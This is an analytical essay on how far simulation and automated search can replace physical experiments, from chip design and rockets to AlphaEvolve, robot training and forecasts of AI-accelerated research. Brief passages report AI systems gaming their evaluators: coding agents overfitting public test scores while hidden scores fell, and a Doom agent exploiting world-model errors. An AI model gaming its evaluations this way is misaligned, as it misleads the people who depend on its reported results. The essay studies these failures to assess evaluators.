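Modules also make the calculation feasible. Engineers simulate the currents in small groups of transistors, record how long each group takes to respond, and then treat it as a block that performs a logical operation. Programs can check a chip with billions of transistors this way, and on some chips machine learning now arranges the larger blocks. But simulating the logic is still slow. A program that simulates 1,000 clock cycles a second needs about 35 days to reproduce one second of a three-gigahertz processor's operation. Engineers use special hardware to speed this up, but they can still test only a tiny fraction of what a chip may have to do.

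Chips fail mostly because of cases nobody tested. In 1994 users found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong. The transistors worked as predicted, but a few entries were missing from a table. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million, and the company then made more use of mathematical proof, which can cover every case. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of custom-chip projects got a working product from their first version, down from 24% two years earlier. The complexity of chips had grown faster than engineers' ability to check them.

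Chip design is still the best evidence for Drexler's view, since each new design needs few physical trials. But designers depend on many experiments in the factory. When a manufacturer moves to smaller transistors, its engineers spend years running test wafers before they can give designers reliable numbers.

### Bombs without tests, rockets with many

The United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons in September 1992, after more than a thousand tests, and then had to keep its remaining weapons reliable without more tests. The government paid for some of the world's fastest computers to simulate an explosion from start to finish. Since the mid-1990s, the directors of the weapons laboratories have reported every year on whether the weapons would still work and whether a test was needed.

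The laboratories could check their programs against records of the old tests, and they also gathered new physical evidence. They kept taking weapons apart to look for damage, fired lasers at tiny capsules of fuel to study fusion, and set off conventional explosives around amounts of plutonium too small for a chain reaction. Plutonium damages itself over decades as it decays, so researchers mixed in a more radioactive form of the metal to make their samples age about 16 times as fast. In 2006 they concluded that most of the plutonium cores would last at least 85 years.

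This is an impressive replacement for physical testing, but it was used to preserve designs that had already worked. Weapons designers have been much more cautious about new designs. The government describes its planned W93 warhead as based on nuclear designs that laboratories tested before 1992. Nobody knows exactly how accurate the simulations of the aging weapons are, because none of those weapons has been exploded.

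SpaceX took nearly the opposite approach with Starship, its largest rocket. The company simulates engines and flights extensively, but it also launches prototypes it expects to lose. The first full Starship flew in April 2023, lost several engines and broke up about four minutes after launch. Its exhaust tore up the concrete under the launch pad. Elon Musk, SpaceX's head, said engineers had expected the concrete to survive one launch because it had survived a ground test of the engines at about half the thrust. On the fifth flight, in October 2024, the launch tower caught the returning booster with mechanical arms.

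Flights have exposed errors that earlier tests missed. SpaceX lost the upper stage of Starship on its seventh flight in January 2025, probably because vibrations were several times stronger than in ground tests and caused fuel to leak. Such vibrations are very hard to simulate because the engines shake the structure, which shakes the fuel, which in turn affects the engines. When a rocket carries no people and the factory is already building the next one, a test flight may be a quicker way to find these problems than simulation.

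Boeing can't work this way with airliners, and the weapons laboratories couldn't either. NASA's Space Launch System shows how slow the more cautious method can be. Engineers analyzed it and tested its parts on the ground for years, and it worked on its first launch in November 2022, about 12 years after Congress ordered it. But the heat shield of the capsule it carried lost chunks of material during the return to Earth, which neither the models nor the ground tests had predicted.

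## What machine learning shows about training and searching in simulation

Machine learning offers a clearer test of simulation than aircraft or rockets do, because the accuracy of simulated results varies so much from one problem to another. These results are always correct for board games but only approximate for robots, where researchers have measured the error. AI research can be placed on the same scale, since developers choose between ideas by training small models and hoping that large ones will behave similarly.

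### Learning a game from its rules

AlphaZero started with the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and no other knowledge of them. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a neural network that takes a position and returns a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how play might continue, favoring moves that the network rates highly and that it has tried least. This produces a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually a better guide than *p*. When the game ends, the rules give the true result, *z*. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

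(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

plus a small term that keeps the network's internal numbers from growing too large. The first part moves the estimate towards the true result, and the second moves the network's choice of moves towards what the simulations favored. The improved network then plays the next games against itself.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, 24 million of shogi in 12 hours and 21 million of Go in 34 hours. A person playing one game of chess an hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years to play as many. This speed depended on 5,000 of Google's specialized chips, which generated the games. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program. The fully trained version won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew 72.

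AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Its network was so much better at choosing which moves to consider that it made up for a search nearly 900 times slower.

Silver and colleagues also suggest why AlphaZero could rely on a network that is sometimes wrong. A program like Stockfish assumes that each side will choose the move with the best score, so one badly overrated position can decide what it plays. AlphaZero averages the network's estimates of many positions, so the errors tend to cancel. The network is in effect a surrogate for playing the game to the end, and every finished game provides an exact result for correcting it. Chemists need laboratory experiments to correct their surrogates as reliably.

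### Programs that improve programs

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system of the same name that searches among computer programs and can work on any problem for which someone can write an automatic test. A database stores earlier programs and their scores. The system puts some of them into a prompt for Gemini, Google's language model, which proposes changes. A fast version of Gemini supplies a wide range of ideas, and a more capable version supplies better ones. An evaluator then runs and scores each new program, and the database uses the scores to decide which programs go into later prompts.

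*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection. Unlike mutations in nature, though, the language model's mutations are guided by what it learned from a great deal of human code. According to *AgentDiscover* (2026), AlphaEvolve keeps its population varied by letting groups of programs evolve separately and by saving the best program of each of many different kinds.

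On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs, and anyone can check such an answer exactly.

Google also used AlphaEvolve to make its own computing more efficient. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. Another change made one calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%, so that calculation must have taken about a twentieth of the training time. Software is unusual in that a physical test can be nearly as fast as a simulated one, since a program's speed can be measured on the real chip in a fraction of a second.

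Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports a wider range of uses. In two days, the system found better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage, where earlier work had taken people months. Schrödinger, the drug-software company, used it to make learned potentials about four times faster to train and run. The speedup lets chemists screen more molecules but doesn't make the potentials more accurate.

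AlphaEvolve's language model doesn't change during a search. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, kept training theirs on the single problem it was trying to solve. Ordinary training rewards a good average, but a discovery needs only one excellent answer, so they had the model maximize

log E[*e*^(β*R*)]

where *R* is an answer's score, E is the average over answers and β sets how much the best answers count. Suppose one strategy always scores 1, while another scores 2 once in a hundred attempts and 0 otherwise. The first has a far better average. With β at 10, the formula gives it 10 and gives the risky strategy about 15.

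The method used a language model that anyone can download. In 50 rounds of 512 attempts, which cost about $500, it wrote a program for one graphics chip that ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry in the same competition. On a newer chip the lead was smaller, 1,161 microseconds against 1,371. The method also set a record on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though it only lowered a bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version of the AlphaEvolve approach, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Some newer systems drop the fixed loop and let a coding agent decide what to try next.

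An automatic test can give an exact score without measuring what the user wants. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four systems like AlphaEvolve. Some of the tasks came from programming contests, where contestants can see a public score but hidden tests decide the ranking. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems checked, improving the public score but not the hidden one. On one problem, a system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another system lost 1,610 despite a higher public score.

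The same recordings show that much of the search was wasted. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Adjusting numerical settings was the most common kind of change, but changes to a program's structure were more likely to help. In a typical run, only four to six steps led from the first program to the best one.

### A proof that nobody has to read

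Proof checkers are the most reliable evaluators. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture held that the number of edges on the shortest path between any two corners of a flat-faced shape grows no faster than a polynomial in the shape's number of faces and dimensions. The optimization researcher Huiberts believed the result without looking at the proof because it came with a certificate from the proof checker Lean (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*).

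Lean can show that the disproof is correct, but not how much it matters in practice. The conjecture attracted interest because the simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems, moves from corner to corner along the edges of such shapes. Huiberts points out that real programs depart from the textbook method, for example by shifting some of the numbers slightly, which avoids the problem. The smallest shape in the disproof also has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. So even a perfect evaluator can be a poor guide to reality if it checks a simplified version of the real question.

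### Agents with physics simulators

Language models can also run the simulators that scientists already use. *GRACE* (Hill and Ryoo, 2026) describes an agent that designs particle detectors. It can start with a fast, approximate simulator and move to ones that need 5, 50 or 500 times as much computation when a question requires more detail. It also checks for physically impossible results, such as a detector recording more photons than the particles produced. Given descriptions of existing experiments without their published performance, the agent suggested improvements in line with upgrades that physicists were known to want. This is a sensible test, but the language model may have learned some of the later history in training.

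In *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, Xia, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) gave agents an industrial simulator of how drug crystals form. A user asked how to change the process to get crystals of a certain size. Without the simulator, the language model suggested cooling the mixture more slowly. With it, the agents compared two cooling rates, found larger crystals at the faster one and recommended cooling faster still. Slow cooling is the usual rule of thumb for growing large crystals, so either the simulator captured something particular to this process or it was wrong. Two specialists rated the answers based on simulation as more correct, but only a real batch of crystals could show which advice was right.

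### From simulated robots to real ones

A robot's policy is the program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Practice on real hardware is slow and breaks things, so engineers often train the policy in a simulator and then copy it to the robot. The policy may fail on the robot because the floor is more slippery, the motors respond later or the camera image is noisier than in the simulator.

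One remedy is to randomize the simulator. For each practice session, the program picks new values for friction, weights, delays and lighting, and the policy has to do well on average over all of them:

maximize E[*R*(policy, ξ)]

where ξ stands for the randomly chosen values and *R* is the score. If the range is wide enough, the real world is just one more variation. A range that is too wide has a cost, because a grip that works on both wet soap and dry rubber may not be the best for either. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube this way, widening the range automatically as the policy improved. Training took about 13,000 years of simulated practice. A separate program worked out which faces to turn. The real hand solved the hardest scrambles 20% of the time.

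Engineers can also measure the real robot and correct the simulator. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) did this with Swift, a drone that raced three human champions around a course of seven gates. They trained a policy in simulation, then flew the drone around the real track and recorded how its motion and position estimates differed from the simulator's. They added these differences to the simulator and trained the policy further. They describe the real flight data as "a small amount". A policy trained in simulation without such corrections flew poorly.

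Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. Eight of its ten losses came from collisions with a gate or the other drone. The result was a milestone in 2023, but the corrections applied to one drone on one track. The vision system could fail if the lighting changed, and Kaufmann and colleagues had not trained Swift to recover from a crash, although the human pilots could do so.

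Researchers now routinely measure a simulator's validity by running the same policies in it and on a real robot. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), five policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on a real robot arm, with a correlation of 0.90. The orders would match by chance only once in 120 times. Four of the policies had learned the tasks from simulated demonstrations alone. In *Tacinf* (2026), which simulates touch, the correlation was 0.96 even without two policies that never succeeded.

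*DREAM* (2026) reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between simulated and real success rates on two tasks. It compared only three policies, however, and a random ordering of three policies would be correct one time in six. Success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower in the simulator than on the real robot, but this error did not change the ranking, as with the Wrights' Smeaton coefficient.

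A simulator's validity also depends on the task. *X2Real* (2026) compared how a policy trained entirely on real robots performed on those robots and in a simulator. For general tasks, such as putting a bowl on a table, the correlation between success rates was 0.96. Over all tasks, including ones that needed precision, the correlation between scores was 0.84. On general tasks in the simulator, the policy often failed at first but succeeded on a later try. When it had to put glasses on a shelf, however, a small error could ruin the attempt.

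These correlations are high compared with the validities drug researchers probably have to work with. But they were measured on a handful of finished policies, and searching millions of candidates for the highest simulated score could lead to overoptimization.

### Training inside a prediction

Writing a simulator by hand takes a lot of work, and some things, such as cloth or crowded streets, are very hard to describe in equations. A world model is a neural network that instead learns from recordings to predict what will happen next. An agent acts for a while in the real environment, and the world model learns from the results. The agent then practices inside the model's predictions, returns to the real environment with an improved policy and collects more data.

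Training a robot with a world model, a simulator learned from data, can greatly reduce the number of physical trials. In 2022 Philipp Wu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used one to train a four-legged robot that started on its back. It learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, with no hand-written simulator.

Errors build up because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. Suppose every step adds an error of size ε, and the situation multiplies existing errors by *g*. After *H* steps the total error is

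ε × (*g*ᴴ − 1) / (*g* − 1)

With ε at 1% and *g* at 1.1, the error is 32% after 15 steps and more than 1,100% after 50. If *g* is 0.9, as when a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl, the error never exceeds 10%. Dreamer, the method behind Wu's robot, therefore simulates only about 15 steps at a time and uses a second network to estimate how well things will go after that, as AlphaZero does with *v*.

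An agent can also learn to exploit the errors. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in the video game *Doom* using only a world model's predictions. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from ever firing. It survived an average of 2,086 time steps inside the model but only 193 in the real game, where an agent moving at random averaged 210. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the predictions more random, so the trick no longer worked reliably. The agent's average inside the model fell to 918, but in the real game it rose to 1,092.

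Newer world models are good enough to compare robot policies on some tasks. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested policies from 20 starting positions on each of four tasks, in the world model and on a real robot, and found strong positive correlations between the two sets of results on all four tasks. The starting positions came from the same range as the model's training data, where its predictions should be most reliable, so a policy that takes the robot outside that range would be a harder test.

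### The dispute over chip layout

In 2021 a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in *Nature* that a learned policy could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. The policy places one block at a time. A quick formula then scores the layout by the estimated length of its wires and how crowded they are. Slower programs later provide the real test by calculating the speed and power use of the complete design. The team first trained the policy on other chips so that it could apply what it had learned to a new one.

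In 2023 a group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and tested it on public designs. It usually did worse than human experts, a commercial program and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as it goes on. The group also found that the quick score was a poor predictor of the finished layout's quality. Igor Markov, who works for a company that sells chip-design software, argued that Google's comparisons were unfair and that its method had benefited from starting positions from a commercial program.

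Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in 2024 that Kahng's group had not trained the policy on other chips first, which was central to the method. They said the group had also used much less computing power, stopped the training too early and tested on older kinds of chips, and that removing the starting positions made no measurable difference. Google had by then used the method in several generations of its AI chips. *Nature* looked into the complaints and published an addendum in 2024 but did not retract the paper.

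Google's objection about prior training is serious, and its chips show that the method produces usable layouts. But the chips don't show that learning was necessary, because outsiders can't run simulated annealing on the same designs with the same computing power. Everyone in the dispute agrees that a computer should search for the layout, but they disagree about whether a learned policy proposes better layouts than a much simpler search. Kahng's finding about the quick score suggests that a better evaluator might help both methods.

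### Small models as tests of large ones

Researchers can experiment on an AI system entirely on a computer by changing the training method, training a model and measuring the result. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), AlphaEvolve carried out these steps automatically. It rewrote algorithms that learn to play games, ran each new version on a set of test games and scored it by how little a perfect opponent could win against it.

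The largest models take too much computing power to train more than a few times, so researchers try out ideas on small ones. A small model is real, but it serves as a simulator of a large one, and its validity may be well below 1. Small tests can still be worthwhile. In the best-of-N model, picking the best of 1,000 ideas using tests with a validity of 0.8 gives an expected gain of 2.6, compared with 1.5 for picking the best of ten with perfect tests.

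Some results from small models predict those of large ones very well. A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, usually falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Researchers can also design models so that training settings chosen on a small model work well on a large one. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues adjusted the settings on a model with 40 million parameters (the numbers a network learns), then used those settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and finding its settings took only 7% as much computing as training it.

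Choosing between sets of training data is less reliable. In 2025 Ian Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 different datasets and compared them in pairs. The dataset that was better for a model with 150 million parameters was also better for one with a billion about 80% of the time. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, the share of pairs in the right order is

½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

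so 80% corresponds to a validity of about 0.81. The larger model was only about seven times the size of the smaller one, and the largest commercial models are far bigger than either.

Useful abilities are harder to predict than loss. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed earlier results on specific tasks and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. In the other cases, it could jump suddenly, change direction or show no clear pattern. A developer may therefore know in advance how well a large model will predict text, but not whether it can do a particular job.

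Small tests can also rank two methods in the wrong order, so a researcher who relies on them may discard the method that is better at large scale. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss is *C*^(−0.05) for one method and 1.1 × *C*^(−0.07) for another, where *C* is computing power as a multiple of that used in the small test. The first method is better in the small test, but the second overtakes it at about 117 times the computing power. At 10,000 times, the second method's avoidable loss is about 9% lower.

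Something like this seems to have happened with the most important advance in language models. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Experiments on small models and results from other papers together accounted for less than a factor of 100. Most of the rest came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage looks modest on a small model but grows with computing power.

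This weakens the case that AI research can advance quickly on small experiments alone, including Forethought's expectation that researchers could develop a much better learning algorithm using only digital tasks. Developers can reduce the risk by training a promising method at several sizes and comparing how fast the results improve. The larger runs take most of the computing power, so developers can test only a few methods this way, much as an aircraft company tests only a few wings in the wind tunnel.

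## How much faster search speeds up a whole technology

A faster search shortens only the part of a project that consists of searching. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described this limit for machines that divide a calculation among many processors, and his formula applies to projects as well. If a share *f* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes

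1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster.

In the shopping trip from If Anyone Builds It, travel takes two of the three hours and becomes ten times faster, so the formula gives an overall speedup of 1 / (1/3 + 1/15), or 2.5. Even instant travel would make the trip only three times as fast. For a whole project to go ten times faster, the part that isn't sped up can take at most a tenth of the original time, even if everything else becomes instant. If everything else goes 20 times faster, the limit is about 5%.

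Suppose a drug takes two and a half years to design and seven and a half to get through trials and approval. Designing it instantly would make the whole process only a third faster.

Simulation can do better than this if it also removes physical tests. When BMW stopped building early crash prototypes, it saved the time spent making them as well as crashing them, so *f* should include every test that simulation makes unnecessary. But a company may instead use faster tools to make a better product in about the same time, as Boeing seems to have done with the 787.

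### When people work on the slowest step

*If Anyone Builds It* replies that each step's share of the time is not fixed, because intelligent workers notice whatever is slowest and try to speed it up. Once the shopper has a car, the trip takes 72 minutes, 60 of them in the store. Making the car ten times faster again would save only 11 minutes. Ordering ahead would cut the stop to ten minutes, which would save 50 and make the trip about eight times as fast as it was by horse.

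This is a good reply when somebody knows how to shorten the slow step, in which case a forecast based on today's shares will be too low. It doesn't help when the step has a minimum length, as in a five-year survival trial.

The site's example is the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 and aimed to read the three billion letters of human DNA. According to the site, researchers expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but they finished two years early and $300 million under budget. NHGRI (2003), the U.S. institute that helped lead the project, also announced that the work was finished more than two years ahead of schedule, and The Scientist confirms that it cost less than $3 billion.

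The site also says that researchers mapped most of the genome in the project's final two years, but they did so earlier. Ganguly (2020), in *NHGRI commemorates 20th anniversary of White House event announcing draft human genome*, dates the working draft to June 2000, nearly ten years into the 13-year project. Progress did surge around then, with the share of the genome in public databases rising from about 10% to more than 90% in roughly 15 months in 1999 and 2000. Researchers spent most of the project's last years closing gaps and correcting errors.

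Researchers did work on the bottleneck. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which keeps an archive on the project, lists faster and cheaper sequencing among the project's main goals, and notes that in 1998 researchers still needed to increase their capacity two- to threefold. Planners had therefore counted on better machines from the start. The project went only about 15% faster than planned, taking 13 years instead of 15. With the machines of 1990 it would have taken far longer, but nobody knows how much.

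The genome was also an unusually easy project to speed up. Laboratories could cut the DNA into pieces and read many of them at once, and a rival company, Celera, gave them a reason to hurry. The improvement came from physical machines that read DNA faster, so the project is better evidence for working on bottlenecks than for replacing experiments with thought. NHGRI acknowledged in 2003 that the technology of the time could not read some stretches. Researchers completed the sequence in 2022, using machines that read much longer pieces.

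### What automated laboratories have achieved

Self-driving laboratories are meant to shorten the slow step itself, and King lists catalysts, chemical synthesis and protein engineering among their uses. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of how much the software helps. Other methods needed a median of 6 times as many experiments as the software to reach the same result, with a range of 1.3 to 100 times.

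Most of these studies compared the software with choosing experiments at random, which chemists don't do. In a simple model of a synthesis, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature and the software needed ten, a ratio of about 1.3. On a harder problem with ten dimensions, 50 chemists competed with software to raise the yield of a reaction, using results that a laboratory had already measured. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the software was ahead on average. The software found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists did.

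If experiments take up 60% of a project's time, cutting their number by a factor of six makes the project twice as fast, while cutting it by a factor of 1.3 makes the project only about 16% faster.

Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a much larger search in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making protein outside living cells, the robots mixed them in tiny wells and measured the yield, and the model used the results to design the next batch. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures. (OpenAI gives a total of more than 36,000.) The best one made a test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe.

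Not all of that saving came from the search. Between rounds, people improved the cell extract and the DNA, and they gave GPT-5 the paper that described the earlier record. The $698 figure came from another laboratory's publication, not from a side-by-side test. Results in the small wells also imperfectly predicted results in the larger tubes, where the researchers measured the final costs. Of the six finalists, the mixture that was cheapest in the tubes had the lowest yield in the small wells.

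Each reaction took about 20 hours, so six rounds needed only about five days of reaction time if all the plates in a round ran together. The project took six months, during which people had to buy new ingredients, fix solutions that the robots dispensed badly and prepare each batch of supplies. The reactions took up little of that time, so better automation could speed up this kind of work a great deal.

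Other laboratories still depend on people. Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) reports that automated laboratories now run around the clock in fields from batteries to cancer treatment. At Chalmers University in Sweden, the robot scientist Eve now uses language models to propose and test ideas about yeast, according to Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026).

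Google has built a system that checks a digital copy of the laboratory before moving the robot, to avoid errors such as crashing a needle or drawing up air. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, reports that the system once appeared to have found molecules that were better at binding the protein myoglobin, but controls added later showed that they did not recognize the protein at all. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still review its designs and supervise the robots.

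### Replacing experiments with thought

Forecasts of a much larger speed-up usually assume that extra thought can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that a firm uses when their relative price changes by 1%. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, and a company responds by using 2% more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2.

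Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a fixed supply of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the fixed input sets a ceiling. With equal weights, the standard formula is

output = (½*E*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *E* is the quantity of experiments, *L* is the amount of research labor, and σ is the elasticity. Suppose both start at 1, and labor then grows 1,000-fold while experiments stay the same. If σ is 2, output rises 266-fold. If σ is 0.5, output almost doubles, and no amount of labor can raise it past 2. When σ is 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's with half the work sped up.

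Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this formula to AI research. The question is whether AI systems that do AI research could keep making themselves better without more computers. Such research needs computing power for its experiments, so if labor and computing are complements, even unlimited labor can speed up progress only so much:

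| Elasticity | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Estimates from the rest of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, and one for American manufacturing is about 0.7. Forethought thinks the figure for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. It points out that the economic estimates come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, and that they cover extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. Companies may also reorganize research to make better use of abundant labor.

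Forethought's most important argument is that research needs experiments, and better algorithms let a company run more of them on the same computers. A skeptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that the number of these experiments stays fixed. Forethought replies that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence against a strict limit on progress, though the transformer shows that small experiments can badly understate an idea's value.

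Forethought also argues that the low ceilings are implausible, because AI researchers can think of many ways to use extra labor, such as designing better experiments and stopping failed ones early. This is a judgment, and a skeptic could accept a low ceiling. Forethought gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could make training at least 100,000 times more effective in under a year.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity at four AI companies from how their use of computing and staff changed between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. When they measured computing power directly, the elasticity was 2.58, which would mean that computing and staff are easy to substitute for each other. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run,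 it was about zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The data are too limited to show which is right. They include only 27 observations, and no public figures show how much computing most companies use for research. Whitfill and Wu therefore assumed that it was always a third of what companies used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could badly distort the second result, because it makes the number of large experiments constant. Forethought's range is also too narrow for any such study to confirm. Going from 0.83 to 0.91 raises the ceiling from 32 to 1,024, but the standard errors in both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates are larger than that 0.08 difference.

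Computing for experiments could run short, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists human labor, the computing needed to run AI researchers, and the computing needed to train new models as possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency, which lets AI do the same tasks with less computing, from capability, which lets AI take over tasks that only people could do before. In Amdahl's terms, greater efficiency raises *s* and greater capability raises *f*. When tasks are complements, greater efficiency soon stops helping much, and further progress depends on reducing the share of work that only people can do.

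### A million researchers at once

Even if AI could do all the research, a million copies might not work a million times as fast as one. Trammell (2026) observes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second team adds almost nothing if it makes the same discovery as the first, whereas a second factory doubles production. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different useful problems at the same time and combine what they find.

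Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test one improvement before they can use the result to choose the next. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes in parallel without stopping the line. Simulation can therefore speed up each test and also raise the number of people who can usefully work at once.

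In this account, the pace of progress after AI takes over research depends on how quickly such tools improve. If they improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but more gradually. If they improve more slowly than technology as a whole, progress may become faster without continuing to accelerate.

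AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy can start with everything another copy has learned, and copies can share code and results immediately. But Trammell notes that today's copies tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than a hundred people would. Training a model also involves steps that must happen in order, so more chips let a company train more models at once but can't always make each one finish sooner.

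Training the largest models can take months, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten it. For instance, if training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company could make the next model ten times larger and train it in a third of the time, or about 20 days instead of two months. Training time could keep falling with each new model, provided that efficiency keeps rising fast enough.

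Nobody has measured how well AI research can be done in parallel. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. That would show, at least for small problems, how large a group can get before additional agents start repeating one another's work.

### More code, fewer extra releases

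Software already provides evidence of what happens when one stage becomes much faster. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. They compared developers who had started using AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that write code while a developer watches, and agents that work alone. The increases were smaller at each later stage:

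| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The figure of 2.8 for commits is the 180% rise in coding activity that news reports usually compare with the 30% rise in releases. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 180% includes the effect of agents that work alone. Eastwood's MIT Sloan School of Management article, *AI boosts worker productivity*, points out that the study did not estimate these agents' effect on releases, because they can't release software. Without them, coding activity rose by 140%, still far more than the rise in releases.

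Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the code, decide what belongs in the product and release it. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the work that arrives from one stage and the human effort at the next. With a fixed amount of that effort, unlimited output from the earlier stage can multiply the later stage's output by at most

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

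where θ is the percentage by which the later stage's output rises, at the start, for each 1% more it receives. If θ is 0.5, free and unlimited code raises the next stage's output by only 26%. If θ is 0.9, it slightly more than doubles it.

The study also looked at four online stores for apps, browser extensions and other software. The number of new products grew, but people used new products no more in their first three months than before. The extra products may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The GitHub data leave out most software that companies make for internal use. They also count releases without measuring their quality, so a team that released the same number of much better programs would appear to have gained nothing.

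In Eastwood's article, Demirer suggests moving staff to the later stages and using smaller teams, which spend less time coordinating. Future AI may also do more of the reviewing. The estimates therefore describe how companies worked with the tools of 2022 to 2026, not a permanent limit. Still, software should be one of the easier industries to speed up, because changes are easy to test and cost almost nothing to copy.

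### What separates the forecasts

Published forecasts of the overall effect differ widely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts that AI will produce a century of technological progress in a decade, the same tenfold acceleration as Amodei's upper estimate for biology. Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), thinks superhuman AI systems would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of taking over technological research.

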